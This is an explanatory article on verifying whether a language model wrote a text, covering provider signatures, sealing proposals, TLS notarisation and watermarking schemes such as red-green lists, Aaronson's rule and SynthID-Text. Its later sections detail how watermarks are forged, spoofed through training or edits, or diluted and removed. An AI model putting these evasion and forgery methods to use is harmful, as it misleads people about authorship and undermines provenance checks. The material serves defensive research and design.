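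Google's Gemini 3 models return an error if a developer leaves out a required signature when the model is using tools. But Google's *Thought signatures* lists two dummy strings that let developers skip the check when they bring in a conversation from another model. Google evidently aims to preserve the model's train of thought, not to prove where a text came from. According to Google Cloud's *thought signatures* page, the signatures never expire, but each is tied to one conversation, model and project.

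Anthropic has since tightened its check to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a reasoning block have changed. This applies to all API accounts on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on some other models.

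The Anthropic and Google signatures help a conversation continue across requests, but they don't let third parties verify where a text came from. An outsider could conceivably use them as a crude authenticity test by sending in someone else's conversation and seeing whether the API accepts it. But the signature contains the reasoning, not the answer that people quote. On four models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use that block.

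### Proposals for public signatures

In *Feature request*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks how to prove to a stranger that a text came from OpenAI's API. Only the developer's own project can retrieve a stored response by its ID, and the developer could have faked a screenshot or edited the JSON. The developer suggests a public verification page or a signature from OpenAI. Someone replies that OpenAI would need a convincing commercial reason to build either.

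The most detailed design for a public system is *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The design borrows from email, where domains publish keys and lists of authorised servers so that recipients can detect forged senders. Under AIRP, the provider attaches a signature, called a "seal", that covers the response, the model's name, the time, a hash of the request and a random identifier from the user. A separate register lists each provider's keys, models and authorised web addresses. The provider also publishes a hash of its keys in its own domain records, so that someone who takes over the register cannot substitute false keys.

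Providers can declare in the register that they seal every response, so that a missing seal is a warning. Flores gives the example of a reseller that charges for model X but secretly uses the cheaper model Y. The reseller can't forge a seal for X, and if it removes Y's seal, the missing seal would alert the customer. If it passes on Y's seal, the customer can read Y's name there. This would catch many of the swaps that Zhang and colleagues suspected, as long as the advertised model's provider has declared that it seals every response and the customer's software checks for seals.

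AIRP suits our passage better than AEX in one respect, because it signs the complete text of a streamed response instead of the individual chunks. To check the passage, a reader needs only the seal and the text exactly as the server sent it, including any asterisks that mark bold type.

Neither proposal is in commercial use. Flores has published open-source software that checks seals and a mock provider for testing it, but no public register is operating. In August 2026 he knew of no provider that signed its responses. The draft expires in February 2027 unless he renews it.

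### Signing from trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The program can generate a key there for signing responses. The chip can then sign a report containing the program's hash and public key, and the chip maker certifies the chip's own key. Anyone who checks the signatures on the report and the response learns which program signed the response. If that program loads only model weights with a known hash, they also learn which model ran.

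Guan suggests using such hardware to issue AEX signatures. Phala, a cloud company, has offered signatures over the hashes of requests and responses for open-weight models that it runs on this hardware. Readers still have to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the data centre. In 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's hardware in an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This weakness is serious if the provider is under suspicion, because the provider often controls the machines.

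### Proofs from the encrypted web connection

Web pages and API responses travel over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. The server proves its identity when the connection opens, but after that both sides protect their messages with shared keys. A user could use those keys to forge a reply, so a recording of the connection can't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevents this by adding a second party, called a notary. The user and the notary each hold part of the user's keys and carry out the encryption together, while the connection looks ordinary to the server. The user must commit to the encrypted reply before getting the notary's part of the key, and so cannot make up a reply afterward. The notary then signs a record of the session. The user can reveal just the passage and hide the rest, such as login details.

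This method needs no help from the provider. It would work for our passage even if the poster had not planned ahead, because the poster could reopen the old conversation in the chat app with a notary present, as long as the app has kept it and doesn't let users edit replies. But a dishonest notary could help the user fake a record, so readers have to trust the notary instead of the provider. The joint calculation also adds a lot of data and delay, and TLSNotary's releases in 2025 were still alpha versions.

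If an AI agent posted the passage, the website could also provide some evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's action sign a receipt containing hashes of the input and output, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it. The receipt would show that somebody submitted the passage with the agent's credentials, but not that a model wrote it.

### Stolen and retired keys

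Anyone who steals a provider's signing key can sign any text and give it any date. In the forum discussion, one participant points out that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some owned by other companies, and that a key on every server would be hard to protect. The original poster suggests a separate, tightly guarded signing service that would need to receive only hashes.

Signatures already sometimes fail when a model runs on several platforms. Anthropic's January incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), describes reasoning signatures from one platform failing on another, and advises developers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's own API and the Amazon and Google clouds. The report does not give the cause. Even after the repair, responses from an eight-hour period could fail if a developer sent them to a different platform.

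Providers limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys regularly. A provider publishes the new public key alongside the old one, starts signing with the new key and then retires the old one. It has to keep the old public key available, or nobody can check earlier signatures. Guan asks providers to do this only until the signed records expire, which is enough for software that checks a response on arrival but not for a dispute a year later.

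Under AIRP, signatures made before a key is retired remain valid. But if the provider marks a key as compromised, every signature made with it fails, whatever its date, because a thief can backdate signatures. The recommended lifetime for a copy of the register is one hour, so software that checks signatures should start rejecting those made with a stolen key soon after the register marks it as compromised.

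The rule also lets a dishonest provider disown an embarrassing response by claiming that someone stole the key used to sign it. Flores concedes that outsiders could not tell whether the claim was true. The claim would invalidate every other response signed with that key, which should deter a provider that has used the key for a year. The deterrent is much weaker if the provider changes keys every hour, even though frequent changes protect better against thieves.

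Flores therefore advises anyone who may need a signature later to save the result of the check and the copy of the register they used. The user could also have an independent timestamping service record a hash of the signed response on the day it arrives. If the provider later reports that someone stole its key in June, a timestamp from March would show that the thief did not make the signature.

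## Watermarking the model's word choices

A watermark is a pattern in the words of a text. The provider creates it while the model is writing and can look for it later with only the text and a secret key. Because the pattern is in the words, it is still there after someone copies and pastes the text. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay can't remove it by deleting the conversation or leaving out a signature.

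The pattern comes from the random draw that picks each token. Normally the software takes its random numbers from an ordinary generator and discards them. To watermark the text, the provider instead uses a pseudorandom function to compute each number from the secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recompute them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as before, but anyone who knows pi can tell afterwards how the players chose them.

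The function uses the last few tokens instead of the token's position in the text, because edits shift positions. If the numbers depended on position, deleting the first word of our 400-token passage would make the detector compute the wrong numbers for all the remaining tokens. Because they depend on the last few tokens, the deletion affects only the next few. For the same reason, the detector doesn't need the prompt or the start of the response.

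### Red and green words

The easiest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each draw, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the probability of every green token. If $P(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, and $g(v)$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, the new probability is

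$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)\,e^{\delta g(v)}}{\sum_u P(u)\,e^{\delta g(u)}}$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the watermark. With $\delta = 2$, the software multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4 and then rescales the total to 1. After "She put the kettle on the", the model gave "stove" 70 percent and "table" 5 percent. If "table" is the only green word among the likely ones, it rises to 28 percent and "stove" falls to 53.

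The detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. In text that has nothing to do with the key, each token is green with probability $\gamma$, the green list's share of the vocabulary. The detector compares the count $G$ in a text of $T$ tokens with what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the detector finds 250 green tokens in our passage. An unmarked passage would have about 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so $z$ is 5. About one in 3.5 million unmarked texts would score that high.

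Now suppose the post contained only the first half of the passage, with 125 green tokens out of 200. The share is still 62.5 percent, but the standard deviation is about 7.1 and $z$ is only 3.5, which occurs by chance about once in 5,000 tries. Longer texts give stronger evidence because, at a fixed share of green tokens, $z$ grows with the square root of the length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of $z > 4$, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A text of only 16 tokens can reach a $z$ of 4 if all of them are green.

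These probabilities assume that each token is an independent test. If a chorus repeats one line 20 times, scoring every token would count the same coincidence 20 times, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence only once.

The scheme's drawback is that it changes what the model writes. A user would rarely notice "table" instead of "stove", but *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, concludes that shifting the probabilities makes the text worse. The study distinguishes this scheme from "distortion-free" ones, in which each token keeps exactly its original probability when averaged over all the numbers that the key might have produced.

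### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working at OpenAI, proposed a distortion-free scheme in 2022. The pseudorandom function gives every candidate token $v$ a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for the token. Suppose "stove" gets $r = 0.6$ and "table" gets $r = 0.9$. Then "stove" scores $0.6^{1/0.7} \approx 0.48$ and "table" scores $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so "stove" wins. "Table" would need an $r$ above 0.96 to beat it.

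Taking the logarithm shows why each token is still chosen with its original probability. The token with the largest $r^{1/p}$ has the smallest $-\ln(r)/p$, which behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, on average $p$ times a minute. The token whose alarm goes off first is chosen. The alarm for "stove" goes off 14 times as often as the one for "table", so it's 14 times as likely to be first, just as in the model's own probabilities.

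Winning tokens tend to have a high $r$, and the detector looks for this. It recomputes the $r$ of each token in the text and adds up

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - r_t)$$

In unmarked text, each term averages 1, so 400 tokens score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. The score $S$ of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, so the provider can calculate the threshold for any false positive rate. Only 1 percent of unmarked 400-token texts score above 448.

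The score of a marked text depends on how much choice the model had. If every token was one of two equally likely options, each term averages 1.5 and the passage scores about 600, ten standard deviations above chance. If every token had a probability of 0.999, the score stays at about 400 and the detector finds nothing. Sander and colleagues give a general lower bound for the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}(S) \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right) H$$

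Here $H$ is the text's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, summed over all the tokens. The factor in brackets is about 0.645. A 400-token text should score at least 529 on average if its entropy is 0.5 per token, but at 0.1 per token the bound drops to 426, which is below the threshold.

Aaronson's rule always picks the same next token when the key and the preceding tokens are the same, so a user who asks the chatbot to try again gets an identical answer. The model can also get stuck in a loop if it repeats a phrase. TextSeal therefore has two keys and picks one at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key was used, so it computes each token's score under both keys and combines them. This weakens the signal, because half or more of the information about each token may come from the wrong key.

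### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It is also distortion-free for each individual token, and it picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws many candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. For each round $\ell$, the pseudorandom function gives every token a value $g_\ell$ of 0 or 1. In the first round, the candidates are paired, and the one with the higher $g_1$ in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again in the second round and compared on $g_2$, and so on until one candidate is left, which becomes the next token.

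A tournament of 30 rounds would need about a billion candidates for every token. The software avoids this by calculating how a round changes the probabilities:

$$P'(v) = P(v)\,\big(1 + g(v) - G\big)$$

where $G$ is the total probability of all tokens with a value of 1. If only "table" has a 1, it rises from 5 percent to 9.75 and "stove" falls from 70 to 66.5. If only "stove" has a 1, it rises to 91 percent. Each token gets a 0 as often as a 1, so over many contexts the gains and losses cancel exactly. The software repeats the calculation for each round, then draws the token. Fewer rounds leave more of the draw to chance, which makes answers more varied but the watermark weaker.

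The simplest detector averages all the $g$ values of the tokens in the text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{mT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t)$$

With $m = 30$ rounds, our passage has 12,000 values. In unmarked text they average 0.5, and if they behave like independent coin tosses, only 1 percent of unmarked texts average above 0.511. A detector can do better by giving the early rounds more weight, since often only one candidate token remains by the later rounds.

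The evidence that readers don't notice these watermarks is fairly good. Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on part of the traffic to its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic. Sander and colleagues had people make 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages and also found no perceptible difference.

### Copied and corrected text

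A passage that the model repeats from its prompt will match a log entry and, if the provider signs responses, have a valid signature. But it will have hardly any watermark, because the model was almost certain of each token. Even the red-green scheme, which changes probabilities, would lower a red token's probability only from 99.9 percent to about 99.3 percent at $\delta = 2$. About half of the repeated tokens will be green, as in any unmarked text.

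This also stops a teacher from framing a student by having the chatbot reword the student's essay. Only the reworded version is watermarked, so the teacher would have to forge the watermark, which is much harder than adding an entry to the log.

If a passage pasted into a model already has another provider's watermark, a word-for-word copy keeps it, because the pattern depends only on the words. For example, if Claude repeats text from Gemini exactly, the copy would still test positive with Google's key but not with Anthropic's.

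Proofreading falls between copying and writing. Suppose Claude corrects 20 of the 400 tokens in our passage. About 190 of the 380 unchanged tokens will be green by chance, so even if all 20 corrections are green, the total is 210 and $z$ is only 1. Claude's scheme is a version of SynthID-Text, but the same arithmetic applies. When Anthropic announced the watermark in August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies could end up with an AI signature on press releases that Claude had only cleaned up or translated. Anthropic's explanation two days later makes this look unlikely for light corrections. The warning does apply to translation, because Claude chooses every word. The EU guidelines exempt AI translation from the duty to mark, but Anthropic marks it anyway.

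The watermark is also weaker in computer code than in prose, although code comments leave more room for it.

### What EU law requires

Providers are now adopting watermarks largely because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires them to mark generated content in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as artificial. The method has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The feasibility condition matters a great deal for text, because Puccetti concludes that no single method meets all the requirements. If a mark survives editing, someone can change what the text says and the provider's mark will stay on it. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove.

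Puccetti therefore recommends both watermarks and metadata for general-purpose chatbots, with logging as a possible supplement. But metadata needs a file format that can hold it, and our passage is plain text in a post. Of the two, only a watermark can stay with text like this.

The Code of Practice had about 190 signatories in July, according to Anthropic. It applies to generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* explains. This threshold leaves out most short replies, in which every token could be green by chance. For example, "Yes, you can take both" is about six tokens long, and all six would be green by chance once in 64 tries. Signatories must also forbid users, in their terms of service, to remove the watermark.

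The duty to mark took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market had until 2 December, according to Axios.

### Which providers watermark text

Anthropic applies its version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it to one region. Its help page on marking lists all the models launched since August and many older ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Text from the Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds is also watermarked. On six of the older models, the watermark may be missing if a developer changes the temperature or other settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. This makes sense, since a low temperature makes the model pick its most likely token nearly every time, and a watermark depends on the model sometimes picking others.

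OpenAI has been more cautious. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain, which it planned to add to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). ChatGPT's text remains unmarked outside the EU. Developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models in the API, where it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source.

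Google uses the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini and has published the code, so other developers can add the watermark to their own models. Google's version is a logits processor, a step that adjusts the model's scores for the possible next tokens before the software draws one.

An investigator should therefore first check whether the model was watermarking its text on the day the passage in the post was supposedly written. A passage from Claude in March 2026 would have no watermark, and neither would one that ChatGPT wrote this week for a user in Brazil. In either case, the absence of a watermark would not show who wrote the passage.

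### How often the detectors work

OpenAI reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It would miss about one in 20 passages the length of ours. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its wording.

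Editing does much more damage. After somebody changed a quarter of the words, the detector found the watermark in only 17 percent of passages. Such a steep fall is less surprising if one counts how many tokens each edit spoils. The number for a token depends on the token itself and on the $k$ tokens before it, so it survives only if all $k + 1$ are unchanged. If someone changes a share $q$ of the tokens, spread at random, the share of the pattern that survives is

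$$(1 - q)^{k+1}$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme uses one previous token, so changing a quarter of the text leaves 56 percent of the surplus. Our passage's $z$ would fall from 5 to 2.8. SynthID-Text normally uses four previous tokens, so the same change would leave 24 percent. If the surplus started out the same, $z$ would fall to 1.2. A provider might still prefer the longer context because it makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out and causes fewer repeats.

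Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate the worst case for a text of 1,000 tokens that are all green. An attacker who changes 200 of them can turn at most 400 red, because each change affects its own token and the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a $z$ of 6.3. But ordinary prose with a weak watermark won't start out all green.

Mixing watermarked text with other text also hides the watermark. Suppose someone pastes our passage, with its 250 green tokens, into a 4,000-token article and writes the rest by hand. The article will have about 2,050 green tokens, compared with 2,000 expected by chance, so its $z$ is only 1.6. TextSeal's detector looks for marked stretches inside a document instead of scoring it as a whole, and Sander and colleagues report confident detection even when only a tenth of the text is marked. Checking many stretches makes a false match more likely, so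 the detector needs a stricter threshold. A 4,000-token article contains 3,601 stretches of 400 tokens. At a threshold of $z = 5$, the probability that any of them passes by chance is at most about one in 1,000.

TextSeal's detector also gives more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice. It estimates which tokens these are by running a smaller language model over the text, which slows detection but not generation. In tests on 400-token answers to everyday questions, TextSeal detected more watermarked answers than SynthID-Text at every level of variety between answers.

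In December the French company Mistral published a watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. It starts from Aaronson's rule but keeps up to 64 sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, so that repeated prompts get different answers. At 256 tokens and a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent, its detector, TextOrca, found between 91 and 95 percent of watermarked responses, a higher share than SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer version of TextSeal achieved with a similar loss of variety. Part of the gain came from the detector alone, since TextOrca also found more of TextSeal's watermarked responses than TextSeal's own detector did.

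Meta, OpenAI and Mistral have each found that their own watermark matches or beats the others they tested. OpenAI published no figures for its comparison, and the companies used different texts, lengths and thresholds, so the results can't be used to rank the watermarks. They do suggest that a provider could now set a false-positive threshold much stricter than 1 percent on a few hundred tokens of unedited prose and still detect most marked texts. The stricter threshold matters more to someone falsely accused of using a chatbot than a slightly higher detection rate.

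### What a positive result is worth

The table gives the probability that the model was involved if the detector flags our passage. We calculated it by applying the earlier formula for flagged texts to the published rates, using 93 percent for Mistral, the middle of its range.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | If 50% likely before the test | If 1% likely before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
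| 80% (textGrain, 200 tokens) | 1% | 98.8% | 44.7% |
| 95% (textGrain, 400 tokens) | 1% | 99.0% | 49.0% |
| 93% (Mistral, 256 tokens) | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.4% |

Doubling the passage's length hardly changes the result, while the lower false positive rate changes it a lot. The prior probability matters most. A prior of 50% might be reasonable for a single post by someone who says openly that they used the chatbot. One percent would be closer for a school that runs every essay through the detector in a subject where few students cheat, and more than half of the flagged essays would then be honest work.

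How someone picked the passage also matters. A critic who tests 100 human-written passages at a 1 percent false positive rate has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one flag, and can then post only that one. Limiting who can use the detector makes this harder.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how strong the evidence is. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the red-green test flags any text with a $z$ above about 2.3. Suppose marked passages of 400 tokens usually score 5, give or take 1. A passage that scores 2.4 gets a flag, but that score is rarer among marked passages than among unmarked ones, so it should slightly lower one's confidence that the model wrote the passage. A passage that scores 5 gets the same flag, but that score is over 200,000 times as common among marked passages as among unmarked ones. Anyone relying on a detector should therefore ask for the score, though OpenAI's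 detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

Even a very high score doesn't always mean that the provider's own model produced the text. Sander and colleagues found that a model they trained on another model's watermarked output picked up a detectable trace of the watermark. They present this as a way to catch companies that copy a rival's model, but it also means that such a copy could produce text that tests positive with the original provider's key. The trace may be too faint to show in 400 tokens, but a provider that knows of such copies should allow for them before it accepts responsibility for a passage.

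Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation, the conversation or the date. If the post says that the chatbot wrote the passage on 14 November, the detector can support the claim that the chatbot wrote it, but only a log entry or a signed response can support the date.

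## How watermarks are forged, and designs that resist it

Suppose someone writes 300 hateful words, forges a chatbot's watermark in them and posts them as the chatbot's work. The provider runs its detector to clear itself, and the detector finds the watermark. A low false positive rate accounts only for accidental matches, and here it strengthens the accusation by giving people a reason to trust the detector.

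Forgers, whom researchers usually call spoofers, don't have the watermark key, so they need genuine output from the model. If they collect enough of it, they can learn the watermark's pattern and write new text that contains it. They can also edit a single output, replacing a few words to change its meaning while leaving most of the watermark in place.

### Learning the pattern from outputs

Outsiders can learn a watermark because the key stays the same across conversations. If the key makes "table" green after "the", the model will write "the table" slightly more often than it otherwise would, for every user. Distortion-free watermarks have this weakness too, since they leave the probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible keys, and a provider normally uses only one key.

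*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a small model can learn such habits. The attacker trained a smaller open-weight model on 10,000 outputs from a watermarked model, with no key, no detector and no knowledge of the scheme. The attacker then measured how the training had shifted the small model's word choices, and amplified that shift while the model wrote new texts. The table gives the share of texts that the detector flagged at a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent. The ranges cover two pairs of models.

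| Watermark and kind of text | Genuine output | Small model before training | After training on marked output | Forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green, creative writing | 68–82% | 11–14% | 44–65% | 76–93% |
| Red-green, book reports | 75–79% | 8–9% | 34–93% | 70–99% |
| SynthID-Text, creative writing | 97–98% | 6–15% | 38–43% | 84–89% |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | – | 7–9% | 11–18% | 6–13% |

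Forgeries of the smaller victim model's red-green watermark passed more often than its genuine outputs did, at 99 percent versus 79 percent on book reports and 86 percent versus 68 percent on creative writing. A provider keeps its watermark weak to protect text quality, but a forger can make it stronger. SynthID-Text was much harder to forge on book reports, where forgeries passed about as often as text from the untrained model.

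The untrained model's texts had no watermark, so about 1 percent of them should have passed, but 6 to 15 percent did. The threshold was evidently too lenient for these texts, so the forgers' success rates throughout the table are probably somewhat too high as well. One success rate fell from 70 to 49 percent with 4,000 outputs instead of 10,000, and only 43 to 55 percent of forgeries passed when the victim came from a different family of models.

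A forger who wants to blame a provider for a particular text has a harder task, because the text must keep its meaning. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to reword a given text so that it would pass as watermarked. The attacker needed only 100 pairs, each an unmarked text and the watermarked model's rewording of it, and again had no access to the detector. The paper tested six watermarks on 400 texts of 500 tokens each, and counted a success only if the reworded text also stayed close to the original in meaning. A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded between 36 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the watermark. The paper didn't test SynthID-Text.

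The 62 percent was for a distortion-free watermark called PF, and it may be partly luck. In a separate test, the same model succeeded 21 percent of the time after training on 50 pairs, 61 percent after 100 and 25 percent after 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that PF's pattern becomes harder to capture with more data. A model trained on PF's outputs also passed the detector for EWD, a red-green scheme, 52.5 percent of the time. Unrelated keys should produce unrelated patterns, so either the two schemes shared a key in these tests or the detector reacted to something besides the watermark.

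DITTO did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, with success rates of 1 to 37 percent against the basic red-green watermark. The tests also required texts to keep their meaning, which explains at least part of the gap. Against EWD, 94 percent of DITTO's texts passed the detector in the best-documented case, but only 56 percent both passed and kept the meaning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared two older attacks on red-green watermarks under the same rules, with 100 forgeries in each of eight runs. None of the natural texts passed the detector, so the detector's threshold was not too lenient. Forgeries made with De-Mark passed 98 to 100 percent of the time, but 47 to 64 percent when an AI judge also had to rate the text at least 3 out of 5. Forgeries made with the other attack, JSV, passed 0 to 1 percent of the time. De-Mark sends its own prompts to the model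 and uses the scores for possible next tokens, while JSV works from outputs collected beforehand. Hiding the scores would not protect a provider much, because De-Mark still passed 82 to 96 percent of the time when An and colleagues ran it without them.

All these attacks targeted open-weight models with at most 20 billion parameters, which the researchers had watermarked themselves. A commercial chatbot may be harder to imitate. Mistral's 64 sets of keys, for example, should dilute the pattern that a forger sees, and a longer context gives the forger more combinations to learn. But a provider would be unlikely to detect a forger from the number of queries, since 10,000 responses are only 0.001% of the daily output of a provider that sends a billion a day.

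### Changing what a genuine output says

In piggyback spoofing, a forger edits one genuine output, so they don't need to learn anything about the watermark. Suppose the chatbot did write our 400-token passage, as advice about a medicine, and one sentence begins "Never double the dose". The forger changes "Never" to "Always" and posts the result.

Changing ten words is more than enough to reverse a recommendation or add a slur, but it barely weakens the watermark. In the basic red-green scheme, ten scattered changes would affect 20 tokens and remove about 2.5 green tokens on average, lowering the passage's $z$ from 5 to 4.75.

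*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine existing watermarks, including SynthID-Text, could tell genuine texts from watermarked texts into which GPT-4.1 had inserted malicious content. A classifier confirmed that the altered texts were malicious. The nine watermarks had an average AUC of 0.49, and SynthID-Text scored between 0.45 and 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

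The DualGuard watermark uses two patterns. A small neural network reads the text so far and picks one pattern if the text seems harmless and the other if it seems malicious. If the model writes something malicious, that part will have the second pattern. If a forger adds it later, the detector looks for the second pattern but finds words that the model chose under the first. The provider could therefore tell whether its model wrote the malicious part, which matters more to an accused provider than whether the text contains a watermark.

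DualGuard detected altered texts with an average AUC of 0.93, but at a false positive rate of 5 percent it caught only 26 to 78 percent of them, depending on the model and the kind of text. It also relies on the network detecting malice. A forger who changes "Never" to "Always", or a dose from 50 milligrams to 500, can make a text dangerous without writing anything that sounds hostile.

### Robustness helps the forger too

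Providers want a watermark to survive light editing, because otherwise a student could remove it by changing a few words. But a watermark that survives 20 harmless corrections will also survive 20 malicious edits, because detection doesn't depend on why the words were changed.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. They generated 500 texts for each combination of two small models and two kinds of prompt. They then either had an AI model reverse the sentiment by changing a limited share of the words, or had a program replace 5 or 10 percent of the tokens at random. To give ordinary watermarks a chance of detecting these changes, they treated an unusually low score as a sign of tampering and set the threshold so that 1 percent of intact texts would fall below it.

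No ordinary watermark flagged more than 23.1 percent of the altered texts in any test. The worst, which flagged none in half of the comparisons, bases its pattern on the meaning of the preceding text so that rewording won't disturb it. SynthID-Text flagged at most 13 percent, but the researchers based its pattern on one previous token instead of the usual four. When 5 percent of tokens are changed, about 90 percent of the pattern survives with one previous token and 77 percent with four, so the usual setting should reveal somewhat more tampering.

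### Pairing a robust watermark with a fragile one

A provider can escape the choice by using two watermarks, one that tolerates edits and one that breaks. Feng and colleagues call their version Cocktail. It uses SynthID-Text's tournament, but splits the 30 rounds between two keys. In the robust rounds the pseudorandom numbers depend on one previous token, so an edit spoils only a couple of them. In the fragile rounds they depend on the whole text up to that point, so a single edit spoils every number after it. The detector computes a score for each key and gives one of three verdicts:

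- If both scores are high, the text is intact.
- If only the robust score is high, somebody has tampered with it.
- If the robust score is low, the detector reports no watermark.

Copying text from a chat window can change invisible details, which would break the fragile watermark even though the wording is the same. Cocktail therefore normalises the text before computing any numbers, as a provider does before a log lookup. It ignores capitalisation, extra spaces and invisible characters, and treats lookalike letters from other alphabets as the same letter.

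Cocktail flagged 89.5 to 100 percent of the altered texts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It still attributed at least 99.7 percent of unedited texts and 79 to 92 percent of reworded texts to the model. A provider can adjust this tradeoff by allocating the rounds differently. In one setting, giving the robust watermark four rounds for every one given to the fragile watermark, instead of splitting them equally, raised detection of reworded text from 82.0 to 92.4 percent and lowered detection of reversed sentiment only from 99.4 to 97.2 percent.

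The design can miss tampering at the end of a text. If a forger changes the 391st token of our passage, the first 390 keep their fragile numbers and the score barely changes. The forger could therefore add a vile closing sentence and still get the verdict "intact". Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scoring the final stretch separately. The design also raises false alarms on quotations. If a journalist leaves out the first sentence, every fragile number changes and the detector reports tampering, even though the remaining words are genuine. A fragile watermark that depended on only the previous 200 characters would work again after the first few lines of an excerpt. In Feng and colleagues' tests, such a watermark still caught 88 percent of tampering, but one that depended on 40 characters caught 7 percent.

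A result of "tampered" also doesn't distinguish a user who fixed a typo from a forger who reversed the advice, or show which words are new. A provider that has kept the original response can find it in its logs and compare the two texts.

It is less certain what happens when a forger learns the pattern from thousands of outputs. Feng and colleagues expect the robust half to be as easy to imitate as existing watermarks. They expect the fragile half to be much harder, because long texts rarely share the same beginning, which leaves few repeated contexts to learn from. The detector would then label the forgery "tampered" instead of "intact". This is an argument, not an experimental result, and even if it holds, the detector would still link the forged text to the provider's model.

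Bileve, an earlier design, uses a digital signature as the fragile part. The software signs some of the tokens the model writes and encodes the signature in the model's next word choices, while a statistical pattern gives a rougher indication of origin. Feng and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, and the signature failed on 91.1 percent of unedited texts. The failures came from converting tokens to text and back. The signature covers the tokens, and a word the model produced as two tokens may become one token when the finished text is split again for checking. Every signature was valid when the researchers checked the original tokens, but someone who finds a passage online has only the text.

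The signature covered only the first 44 tokens, and the model needed another 512 to encode it, so our 400-token passage would be too short to hold it. The writing was also worse, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the words are to another language model) six times that of Cocktail's output. These figures come from the designers of a competing scheme, but anyone who wants to hide an exact signature in text has to deal with its length and with how words are split into tokens.

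### Watermarks that anyone can check but nobody else can make

If a provider published an ordinary watermark key, anyone could use it to forge the watermark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, replace the statistical pattern with a digital signature, which readers can check with a public key. The model first writes a short stretch of about ten tokens as usual. The software hashes this stretch and signs the hash, which gives a signature $\sigma$ of 768 bits. The model then writes one block of about ten tokens for each bit, and the software redraws a block until its hash $H$, which is a single bit, matches:

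$$H(\text{block}_i) = \sigma_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 768$$

Each attempt at a block has an even chance of matching, so the model writes every block about twice on average. A reader with the public key recomputes the 768 bits from the text and checks whether they form a valid signature on the passage before them. The chance that human writing passes is negligible.

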